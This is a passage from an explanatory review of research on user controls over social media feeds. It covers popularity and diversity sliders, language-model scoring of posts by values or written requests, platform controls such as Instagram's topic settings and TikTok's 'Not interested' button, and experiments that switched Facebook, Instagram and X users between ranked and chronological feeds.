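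The art experiment has a similar problem, because people chose for themselves how much to use the sliders. Those who moved them more than five times rated 51 paintings on average, compared with 97 for those who barely touched them, and gave five stars to a larger share (32% against 21%). Yilma and colleagues take this as a sign that the sliders made the search more efficient, but someone who knows what they like may both adjust the sliders more and rate fewer paintings.

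The same study randomly assigned people to have no sliders, two or six, which gives a fairer test. On average, these groups rated 64, 60 and 78 paintings respectively. These differences were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in how many paintings people looked at or collected. The published results don't include how famous or varied the final collections were, even though the sliders controlled those two qualities.

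In Slokom and Bellogin's study, participants clicked on 65.4% of the titles shown in the ordinary personalised mode and 62.1% in the diverse mode, which the researchers interpret as a preference for personalisation. The evidence is weak. If the 1,867 recommendations were split evenly between the modes, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven, even if every click were independent. The clicks weren't independent, because they came from only 22 people, and those people also chose when to use each mode. They clicked on nearly two-thirds of everything they saw, so their clicks are a poor guide to what they would watch.

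There is better evidence that behaviour changes when designers alter the list themselves. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes a test on a news site whose existing ranking heavily weighted popularity. Readers who received a personalised ranking saw a selection less skewed towards popular articles, and the articles they clicked on were slightly more varied. The site reduced popularity bias by using more information about its readers, so turning profiling off would not necessarily have the same effect.

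*WatchLens* (2026) reports a similar contrast for short videos, using 1,000 popular clips from five categories. After each clip, one group got recommendations from the same category and the other got an even mix of all five. People with the mixed recommendations went back to the main feed more often, while a similar share of each group left the site. Which list people got also affected how long they watched. Because the researchers again assigned the lists, the experiment can't show whether anybody would have chosen the mixture.

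Ungruh and colleagues asked 40 Spotify users to pick five songs from each of three lists of 25. One list came from an ordinary recommender, and the other two were re-ranked to reduce popularity bias. According to *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of research on matching recommendations to users' tastes, the differences in popularity measurably influenced which songs people picked but not how satisfied they were. The survey also warns that, in live systems, an adjustment can be too weak to measurably affect behaviour.

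Together, these experiments suggest that a sufficiently different list can change what people choose, but they don't show that people will use an optional control to get one.

### Would people just choose what is popular?

The main objection to popularity controls is that many people may prefer popular things. Jannach, Lerche and Jugovac found some support for this in *Item Familiarity Effects in User-Centric Evaluations of Recommender Systems* (2015). They asked crowdworkers to rate films they knew, then gave each person recommendations from one of five algorithms. Removing unreliable answers left 96 participants, about 20 for each algorithm.

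Participants thought that a list of generally popular films, the same for everyone, best matched their tastes. A personalised method with a strong bias towards popular films came second. Participants were already familiar with about 94% of the films that these two methods recommended. Methods that included more niche films scored lower, and the more unknown films a list contained, the less people thought it matched their preferences. If people with a slider judged their lists in the same way, they would probably move it towards "popular".

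Jannach and colleagues suspected that familiarity was distorting the ratings, because participants could easily judge films they had seen but had to judge unfamiliar ones from descriptions. One personalised algorithm predicted ratings with a typical error of 1.99 for familiar films and 4.55 for unfamiliar ones. The algorithm may have been bad at choosing obscure films, or the participants may have been bad at guessing whether they would enjoy them. Nobody watched the films, so the study can't separate these explanations. A list of films people have already seen may also match their tastes perfectly without giving them anything new to watch.

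However, when MovieLens users had months to use different recommendation algorithms, they most often settled on the one that recommended the least popular films. In an earlier study by the same research group, people compared single lists of ten films, and unfamiliar titles counted against an algorithm. Ekstrand and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar recommendations mainly hurt first impressions and may become an advantage later.

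This evidence isn't conclusive either. The favourite algorithm was also the most accurate at predicting users' ratings, so people may have chosen it for that reason. Users of one of the other algorithms were more likely to try a new one when their list contained more obscure films. The least popular of the three starting algorithms was labelled "non-personalized", which may have put people off regardless of the films it recommended.

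In the music experiment, the list that promoted little-known songs most strongly felt less familiar, but people were no less satisfied with it. Ungruh and colleagues found that unfamiliar songs could give listeners a sense of discovery, which was associated with higher satisfaction. But they had asked people to look for songs to add to their playlists, and someone who wants background music while cooking may well prefer songs they know.

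People often want to hear the same song again, so familiarity in music is more than a measurement problem. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025), a study of listeners on the streaming service Deezer, cites earlier research showing that people tend to like familiar music more and listen to it more often. The study combines listening records with a survey of people's interest in unfamiliar music, because this interest varies from person to person.

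People on MovieLens also want different things. Most of the 17 interviewees wanted films they already knew or films like those they had seen, but ten also wanted suggestions they had never heard of. After the experiment, people with the slider put their preferred level at 3.2 out of 5 on average. This is close to the middle, where the slider started, so the average may reflect the default as much as their taste.

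The objection is therefore a good reason not to expect everyone to choose niche content, but it doesn't justify withholding the option, because the average preference is a poor guide to any one person's. Whether people who choose niche content can affect what other users of a platform see is a separate question.

### From films and paintings to social feeds

The uptake results probably give only a rough upper limit for social feeds. MovieLens users visit the site to get recommendations, and the people in the art experiment were paid to choose paintings. Many people open a social feed to pass a few minutes, so they have less reason to look for a setting. But they open it far more often. Most of the MovieLens interviewees who remembered how often they looked for recommendations did so at least once a month, and some saved a batch of films to watch over the following weeks. A lasting setting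 on a social feed could affect hundreds of posts a day after one adjustment.

The list is also closer to what people consume on a feed than on a film service. A person who sees 24 film recommendations might watch one, but a person who scrolls past 24 posts has seen at least part of each. Evidence that a control changes the list is therefore stronger evidence about consumption on feeds than about film viewing. People still choose which posts to read, which videos to finish and which links to open, so researchers have to measure these choices separately.

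The result about familiar blockbusters applies less directly to feeds. Most posts are new, so having seen them before can't explain why people prefer them. People may still prefer well-known accounts, familiar jokes or topics that everyone is discussing. They should also be more willing to try an unfamiliar post, which takes a few seconds, than an unfamiliar film, which takes an evening. None of the film, art or music studies tested this.

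A convincing test would give a random half of a platform's users a control that keeps its setting, then compare everyone in the two halves, including people who never use the control. It would record what appeared on users' screens separately from what they watched or read, and run long enough for the novelty to wear off. WatchLens records exposure and viewing separately on its feed and video pages, so researchers could use it for a small version of this test.

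## How do controls over topics, values and written instructions work?

A popularity slider needs only click counts, and a diversity slider needs only a measure of how similar two posts are. If someone asks for more kindness, or for local news without the outrage, the system has to assess each post's topic and tone. Researchers now use large language models for this, either to score every post against the request or to turn the request into rules that an ordinary ranking program can apply.

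### Scoring posts by values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a control for X based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The theory arranges 19 values, such as caring, achievement, tradition and pleasure, in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

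The system sends each post's text, images and links to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, along with definitions of all 19 values and two posts that the researchers had scored by hand. The model returns a score for each value, from 0 (absent) to 6 (strongly expressed). The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The system then ranks posts by the weighted sum of their value scores, whereas X uses a weighted sum of predicted reactions. Tied posts keep the order X gave them.

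Suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.25 and pleasure to −0.5, and leaves the other values at zero:

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Pleasure | Post score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours cook for a sick family | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5.5 |
| A colleague thanks her team for a prize | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3.5 |
| A beach holiday video | 0 | 0 | 5 | −2.5 |

Because the weighted scores are added together, a post that expresses several values weakly can score as high as one that expresses a single value strongly. If caring, tolerance and equality all have a weight of 1, a post that scores 2 on each ties with a post that scores 6 on caring alone.

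The scale has no negative scores, so a post that contradicts a value gets 0, just like a post that has nothing to do with it. For example, a post that mocks refugees and a post about a football result would both score 0 for tolerance. Raising the tolerance slider would lift other posts above both, but it wouldn't move the mocking post below the football one.

The researchers checked the model's scores on 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. The model differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, while a single rater differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model is therefore about as reliable as one human rater, but a one-point error can easily change the order of posts with similar scores.

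### Can people recognise the feed they asked for?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments in 2025. Both used American participants' own For You feeds, which a browser extension collected from X.

In March, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. In each of four rounds, they then saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, each with 20 posts from the same pool of about 270. One feed kept X's order, and the other ranked the pool by a single value that the participant had rated highly. Participants identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of rounds, compared with 50% expected from guessing. About 37% got all four rounds right, compared with 6% expected from guessing.

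Some values were much easier to recognise than others. Participants recognised a feed ranked by caring in 90% of rounds, but one ranked by freedom of action in only 62%. The rate for a feed ranked by not upsetting other people was 47%, no better than chance, although only 17 people saw that feed. Rates were also relatively low for pleasure (69%) and novelty (67%). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that X's own ranking already favours such content, which would make the difference harder to notice. In a later analysis, pleasure and novelty were the two most strongly expressed values in participants' ordinary feeds.

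In July, another 250 people set the weights themselves. They all saw sliders for all 19 values, but each person could move at most one, two, three, four, five or all of them. After watching their feed change as they adjusted it, participants tried to pick out the feed with their settings in four new comparisons. Those who had moved one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, and those who had moved more than one, 61.5%. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell the feeds apart, they recognized their own feed in about 45% of comparisons with one slider and 23% with several.

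Recognition fell between one slider and several, then levelled off. The researchers found no significant steady decline as people moved more sliders, and the comparison of one slider with several was exploratory, so it needs repeating. They think people struggled to keep several values in mind at once. The formula may also contribute, because with one positive weight, the top posts all express the same value if the pool has enough such posts. With five positive weights, a post can reach the top by expressing any of the five values, so the feed has no obvious theme.

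Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the weights they set matched their questionnaire answers only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.39. Someone who cares about tradition may not want to read about it all day, so a platform can't simply infer a person's ideal feed from a values test. The new order had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06), so the sliders clearly change a lot, although a random shuffle would also produce a correlation near zero.

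The experiments tested whether people's settings visibly changed the feed. They didn't test whether people preferred the new feed or read different things as a result. The sliders could only reorder posts that X had already chosen for the For You feed.

### Turning a written request into a feed

Users can write requests that they couldn't express with nineteen sliders, such as "caring, but only in posts about politics". *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a feed from such a request, using posts from the social network Bluesky.

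A language model first turns the request into a broad list of relevant topics and discards posts that fall outside it. It then rates the quality of each remaining post against the full request. For a feed of unbiased American news, for instance, a calm summary with background and a link to a reputable source rates between 0.8 and 1. The same facts without a link rate lower, and a rumour presented as fact rates 0. The system sorts the feed only by this rating, ignoring likes, recency and who wrote the post.

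The researchers separated the two steps because a single combined instruction produced mistakes. A well-written, cheerful post on an excluded topic could get a high rating for its style and appear in the feed. The method needs a lot of computing because the model checks at least 10,000 posts for every feed, which takes up to five minutes.

A bigger difficulty is that people leave out much of what they want. Popowski and colleagues therefore added an interview, conducted by a language model, that covers the purpose of the feed, then its topics, then qualities such as tone. After each answer, users say how important that preference is. One participant asked for news about "my community" and, in response to a follow-up question, specified north-east Ohio. With that detail, the feed had more local news and fewer irrelevant weather alerts.

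The experiment had 400 participants, who all began by describing a feed in their own words. About half then went through the interview. The others wrote a second description with a list of things to consider, such as how they wanted to feel and what they wanted to avoid. Each person compared the feeds from their two descriptions without knowing which was which:

| Second description | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
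|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written with a checklist | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in their original feed. The improvement is modest, but practice alone probably doesn't explain it, because the checklist group also had a second try and gained almost nothing.

The interview could also make a feed too narrow. Some participants called theirs repetitive and preferred the looser original. One had asked for Star Wars posts in both versions and got more of them from the short description. The interview added so many conditions that too few of the 20,000 available posts met them all, and some off-topic posts scored well on the minor ones. Popowski and colleagues suggest warning users when too few posts match.

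### Buttons, filters and requests side by side

An app can offer both written requests and buttons. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) built a version of Bluesky with many kinds of control to see which ones people would use. Its language model tags posts by topic and turns a written request into proposed rules, such as "show less about celebrities", which the user can accept or reject. A fixed formula, rather than the language model, then ranks the feed, so users can trace a change back to a particular rule.

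After a first study with seven people, ten participants tried three versions of the feed controls in sessions of about 75 minutes. The simplest had buttons on each post for requesting more or fewer posts like it. The middle version added keyword and author filters, an editable list of the user's preferences, and a box for written requests. The fullest version also had numerical weights, clickable topics inside each post, explanations of why a post appeared, and a history that let users undo changes.

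With every control available, nine of the ten participants still used the buttons on posts, and only four wrote a request. The other six had already got what they wanted with the other controls. Participants tended to set a general direction with the broader tools and then correct individual results while scrolling. Seven expected to use the buttons all the time but to open the list of preferences only every week or two.

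The buttons are quick to use but don't record why someone pressed them. One participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system recorded a dislike of art and design. Keywords cause a different problem because people think about posts by meaning and type, not exact wording. A participant who wanted research papers noted that a physics paper may never contain the words "quantum physics". Another blocked a diet-related word, which emptied the feed, then got the posts back by switching the rule from matching exact words to matching meaning.

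The clickable topics solved part of this problem. When a post concerned both Elon Musk and podcasts, one user could ask for more of one topic and less of the other. Four participants found a simpler version more demanding than one with more controls, mainly because mistakes were harder to correct. But the number who felt that the controls interfered with reading rose from one with the simplest version to three and then five as more were added.

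None of the versions let people specify the make-up of the feed as a whole. Six participants wanted more variety, more balance or a small but steady supply of new things, and one wanted about 10% of the feed to be chosen without regard to their preferences. Rules about individual posts can't guarantee this, and neither can the value sliders or the interview system, because they also score posts one at a time. A platform would have to add a re-ranking step like the one a diversity slider uses.

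These results come from a small, unusual group of ten people. Most were recruited through groups on the chat service Slack, inside and outside a university, and eight worked or studied in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. If even they wrote few requests, the general public may write fewer, though people with less technical experience might find writing a sentence easier than setting up a filter.

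### What the platforms offer

Instagram's topic settings are the most widely available of the newer controls. Instagram began testing them, under the name Your Algorithm, on its short-video feed, Reels, in October 2025 and extended them to the Explore page in April 2026, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. They have also covered the main feed since June 2026. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* explains that users see an AI-written summary of the topics that influence their recommendations and can ask for more or less of each. Each change a user makes applies to all three feeds.

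In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter who tried an earlier version of the control found that recommendations seemed to adjust quickly after she added snowboarding as a topic, although Instagram had labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. She couldn't ask for fewer adverts.

Threads, another Meta service, lets users adjust their feeds in ordinary sentences. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of, and the feed changes for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). The feature suits temporary wishes, such as following a basketball game or avoiding spoilers for a television series. Android Central's *'Dear Algo,' Threads made it easy for me to control my feed's* reported that it started in the United States, the United Kingdom,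 Australia and New Zealand.

The effect can outlast the three days. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said that if people engage a lot with the requested posts, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them. This works only when someone asks for more of a topic. Someone who asks for less of it has fewer posts to react to, so the old pattern may well return on the fourth day.

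Because requests are public, other users can repost one to apply it to their own feeds. That helps people who don't know what to write, but having to post publicly may deter anyone who wants to avoid posts about an illness or a divorce. Meta's announcement didn't specify whether the company also uses the requests for long-term profiles or advertising, as PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* noted.

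The controls on TikTok and YouTube mostly let users react to what they have already seen. Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, checked both platforms' audit reports for 2024 against the apps. TikTok let users mark videos as "Not interested", filter out keywords, switch to a separate feed of science and technology videos, or start again with the "Refresh" button. Refreshing doesn't suit people who want to keep part of their feed.

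YouTube users could choose topics on the home page, but only from tags that YouTube generated from their existing recommendations. They could also press "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", or delete videos from their watch history. YouTube lets people clear the feedback from the two buttons, which implies that YouTube keeps it until they do. X's muted keywords and blocks simply remove posts.

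Bluesky lets users choose the whole ranking rule. Anyone can build a custom feed and publish it for others. Tools such as Skyfeed and Graze let people assemble one from topics, keywords, authors and emotional tone. According to Popowski and colleagues, tens of thousands of custom feeds are available, and some have tens of thousands of users. Most people therefore don't need to write any rules, but they depend on whoever maintains the feed. Meta's *User Control* lists a simpler version on Threads, where users can create feeds about certain topics or from specific people.

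Which of these features count as control is partly a matter of definition. The accounting firm KPMG, which audited TikTok under the DSA, judged the app's options insufficient. KPMG argued that a keyword filter shrinks the pool of videos without changing the main factors in the ranking, and that ordinary interactions such as likes don't count because they are already among those factors. Another firm, EY, approved fairly similar options on Instagram and YouTube. Fabbri reports that both firms mainly compared the platforms' documents with what users could find in the apps. This comparison can confirm that the options exist but can't show whether they work.

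### Do the buttons work?

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, ran the best-known early test in 2022. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to YouTube. When they pressed it, the extension secretly pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, chosen at random. "Don't recommend channel" worked best, but volunteers generally found YouTube's controls ineffective. However, they could still watch similar videos afterwards, which could have cancelled out the buttons' effect.

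Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, removed this uncertainty by using automated accounts. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics, then tried to get rid of the topic by repeating one action up to 40 times. These are the average changes in the topic's share of home-page recommendations:

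| Action | Change |
|---|---|
| Press "Not interested" | −88% |
| Delete videos from the watch history | −77% |
| Press "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Dislike videos watched earlier | −45% |
| Watch politically neutral news | −38% |
| Open and dislike recommended videos | −30% |
| Only refresh the page | +32% |

Only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" significantly reduced recommendations on all four topics. "Don't recommend channel" removed the chosen channels almost completely, but YouTube replaced some of them with similar channels. This may explain why the control did better in Mozilla's test, which measured how closely new recommendations resembled the rejected video, than in a test of whole topics. The exact percentages are uncertain because each combination of topic and action had only five accounts, with ten recommendations each.

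None of the actions significantly affected the recommendations shown beside a video while it plays. A user could therefore remove a topic from the home page and still see it after opening a video.

Many people also don't know the buttons exist. Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults and estimated that 44% of YouTube users had never heard of "Not interested" and about 65% had never heard of "Don't recommend channel". Among people who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. They rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5.

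In the most detailed audit of TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, so that they could treat identical accounts differently. In a first test, accounts with an interest in cooking each received another 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it, and 4.75% for those that marked it "Not interested". Compared with continued watching, the button cut the share by 84%, to about the level of an account that had shown no interest in cooking. A person would still see nine or ten cooking videos in every 200, which may be why many users believe the button is broken.

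The researchers then ran 15 longer tests, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, the button reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did. In the other five, skipping worked about as well. These results matter because skipping a video is easier than finding the button, which TikTok hides in the share menu or behind a long press.

Some accounts then began watching the topic again. Their feeds soon contained significantly more of it than those of matching accounts that kept rejecting it. This happened in 11 of the 15 tests after skipping and in 5 of the 15 after using the button, so explicit rejection was harder to reverse but not permanent.

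Whether that is a fault depends on the person. Someone who has rediscovered cooking would want the videos back, while someone trying to stop gambling would want the refusal to hold even in a weak moment. TikTok can't distinguish these cases from viewing alone, but it could if users were able to set how long a refusal lasts.

The automated accounts were also more single-minded than people, rejecting every video on one topic and never developing a new interest to replace it, so Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would get the same results. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments after three years and got substantially different results. Watching a video had the strongest influence on the feed, and the accounts' data, obtained under EU data protection law, suggested that TikTok may sometimes ignore explicit actions such as likes and follows.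 An audit can therefore go out of date within a few years, or measure how a platform treats suspected bots instead of people.

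## What happens when people are moved to a chronological feed?

Buttons and filters adjust a platform's ranking, while a chronological feed replaces it with time order. Two large randomised experiments tested the effects of switching, one on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and one on X in 2023. In both, people who gave up the ranked feed saw noticeably different posts, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Some people in the X experiment switched the other way, from a chronological feed to the ranked one, and their views on several issues became more conservative.

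### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

In August 2020, some American adults saw an invitation to a research study at the top of their Facebook or Instagram feed. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part in an experiment on ranking, according to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs article *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group on each platform saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranking. The researchers also invited participants to complete five surveys and to allow tracking of their activity outside the two platforms (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

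Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and their colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023. The academics worked with Meta's researchers. Under their agreement, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings. Michael Wagner, a professor who assessed the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence.

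The chronological feed cut the time people spent on the platforms by about a fifth. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the research team's summary, compares participants with the average monthly user. Those with the usual ranking spent 73% more time than average, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79).

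Some of that time went to other apps. Iyer reports that, over the whole study, people with chronological feeds spent 2.2 more hours on TikTok (a 36% increase) and 5.6 more hours on YouTube (20%). Together, that is about five more minutes a day on two services that also use recommender systems, so people partly replaced one ranked feed with another.

The chronological feed also changed what people saw:

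| Content | Platform | Average share of feed | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% |
| Political | Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | Facebook | 3.2% | −43% |
| Uncivil | Instagram | 1.6% | no decrease |

On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources rose from about one post in 38 to one in 23, probably because a purely chronological feed can't demote unreliable sources. Uncivil posts became rarer, perhaps because the reactions they provoked no longer moved them up the feed.

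These figures are shares of a feed that people used less. If the number of Facebook posts they saw fell in proportion to the time they spent there, they saw about a third more untrustworthy content in total, less than half as much uncivil content, and roughly 9% less political content.

The chronological feed also changed the political mix of posts on Facebook. The share from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other political side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences made up more of the feed.

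Guess and colleagues had expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation, political participation and knowledge of the campaign. They found no significant effect on participation, including voting, or on campaign knowledge. Nor did they find a significant effect on polarisation, either in people's views on issues or in their feelings towards the two parties (affective polarisation).

The project's leaders suggested that three months may have been too short, that the platforms had already existed for many years, or that people had other sources of political information. Participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends saw and shared.

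It's also possible that less incivility reduced hostility while more misinformation increased it. Another experiment from the 2020 election makes this less likely. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that cutting content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% had no measurable effect on attitudes either.

### The ranking changed during the experiment

Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The 2023 paper did not report these changes, although they altered the feed it compared with the chronological one. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argues that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

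In a separate set of Meta data on views of news links, the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than in the rest of the surrounding year. That period covers a little over half of the experiment.

If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment, its usual share would have been roughly 3.4% (2.6% ÷ 0.76). The chronological feed, at about 4.4%, would then have contained 28% more untrustworthy content than the ranked feed, instead of 69% more.

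The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the changes weren't in force for the whole experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of false election claims may have hidden part of the changes' effect.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. In September 2024, *Science* published an editorial about the dispute. According to a press report reposted on Slashdot as *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, one of the journal's editors said that no correction was warranted but that, with an election coming, the journal cared about how people cited the paper. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions, and both Meta and its research partners said the company had no control over the paper's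 conclusions. Those statements address the suspicion of interference, but not how the ordinary ranking would have compared. *Science* published a correction to the paper on 6 December 2024.

The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding about attitudes. With the ordinary ranking, the two feeds would probably have differed less in untrustworthy content, and a smaller difference is no reason to expect a larger effect on people's opinions. But the emergency changes may have altered the ranked feed in other ways, and Meta has not disclosed the exact timing and effects of most of them.

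### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that didn't need the platform's help, because X already let users choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological Following feed. In the summer of 2023, the polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid $2.50 to those who used it and returned for a second survey. The 4,965 people who finished spent an average of seven weeks in the study.

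Before the experiment, 76% of them had been using the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% had been using the chronological one. Since the draw ignored these earlier settings, about half of each group had to switch. The study therefore contains two experiments, one on turning the algorithm off and a smaller one on turning it on:

| | Stayed chronological | Chronological to ranked | Stayed ranked | Ranked to chronological |
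|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Average share of Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

The first two columns differ significantly in every row, but the last two don't differ significantly in any. "Republican priorities" refers to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime.

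Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved people towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the political range to about the 55th percentile. That shift is small for one person but could matter across millions of users. Switching the algorithm on also raised engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations.

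Switching the algorithm off moved the political index by only 0.02, in the conservative direction. The published figures imply a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a liberal shift as large as the conservative shift from switching the algorithm on.

The effects in two groups can be equal even when only one group's result is statistically significant, so the difference needs its own test. If switching on and switching off had equal and opposite effects, the two estimates would sum to about zero. They sum to 0.14, with an approximate interval from 0.05 to 0.24, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

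The evidence of asymmetry is much weaker for engagement, which fell by 0.06 when the algorithm was off. That fall was not statistically significant, but its size was not clearly different from that of the 0.14 rise either.

Neither switch significantly affected party loyalty, affective polarisation or wellbeing. The estimates for a combined measure of party loyalty and polarisation were almost exactly zero. On an index where higher scores mean lower wellbeing, people moved to the ranked feed scored 0.03 standard deviations higher and people moved away from it scored 0.01 higher. A small effect on wellbeing remains possible, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that a chronological feed will make people happier.

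The political shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

### The feed people received and the feed they used

All these are intention-to-treat estimates, which compare people by the feed researchers assigned them, whether or not they used it. This keeps the groups comparable. If researchers dropped everyone who went back to their old feed, they would be comparing unusually patient people in one group with a different mix of people in the other.

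The drawback is that people who ignore their assignment dilute the measured effect. In the second survey, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who installed a browser extension that recorded their setting, the figure was 89%. One can adjust for this by dividing by the difference in actual use:

effect of using the ranked feed ≈ effect of assignment ÷ (share using it in the ranked group − share using it in the chronological group)

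If 85% of each group complied, 85% of the ranked group and 15% of the chronological group used the ranked feed. The effect of using it would then be 0.12 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues made a fuller version of this adjustment and describe the results as very similar to the unadjusted ones.

The unadjusted figure may be more useful for predicting what would happen if a platform changed everybody's feed, because a platform can't rely on people to keep the new setting. But the participants had money at stake and received two reminders. Without these, more of them would probably have switched back, and the effect of assignment would have been smaller.

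### Following what the algorithm shows

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm has a lasting effect because it shows people accounts that they then follow. If they later return to a chronological feed, they still see posts from those accounts.

The browser extension provided evidence for the first step by saving the first 100 posts in each of a participant's two feeds. The language model Llama 3 classified the posts, and the researchers checked its labels against human judgements. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the ranked feed and 21.5% in the chronological one, while news organisations wrote 11.3% and 26.7%. The ranked feed had more conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%) and slightly more liberal ones (33.0% against 32.0%).

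The researchers then looked at whom 2,387 participants followed at the end. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. These percentages come from only 556 people, so the gap amounts to about ten people. A finer measure, the share of conservative activists among the accounts each person followed, rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and the 95% interval excludes zero. The researchers found no significant change in following liberal accounts or news outlets.

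The extension saved both feeds, so the researchers could also see what people would get if they went back to the chronological feed. After several weeks on the ranked feed, participants' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This difference did not exist before the experiment. People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no significant change in the kinds of accounts they followed.

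This is good evidence that the ranked feed can change a chronological feed, but nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so it did not directly test whether the algorithm's political effects persist. The claim that they do combines results from two different groups, people who gained the algorithm and people who lost it.

The experiment also didn't vary follow lists independently of feeds, so it can't show how much of the shift in opinion came from newly followed accounts and how much from the other posts people saw. People may keep an opinion because they have already formed it, even if they never see those accounts again.

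The survey answers are consistent with either version of persistence. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. For example, 40.9% and 41.0% respectively had a negative view of Zelensky. We would expect this pattern if ranking shifts people's views to a new level and keeps them there. But the researchers did not randomly assign people's starting feeds, so the similarity may have other causes.

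### Were the two groups different to begin with?

The political shift appeared only among the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, having chosen it over X's default. They were slightly older on average than the other participants, and more likely to have a degree (63% against 56%) and to use X for serious news (73% against 68%). Perhaps such people respond more strongly to new political content, and the other 3,759 would not have reacted even when the algorithmic feed was new to them.

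Gauthier and colleagues tested this by giving more weight to participants who resembled the opposite group in age, education and other recorded characteristics. The asymmetry remained. They also used these characteristics to calculate how likely each person was to have started on the chronological feed, and this likelihood didn't predict the size of the effect. Neither check can rule out differences that the survey didn't measure. One that the researchers mention is a desire for control, which might influence both the choice of feed and the reaction to a new one.

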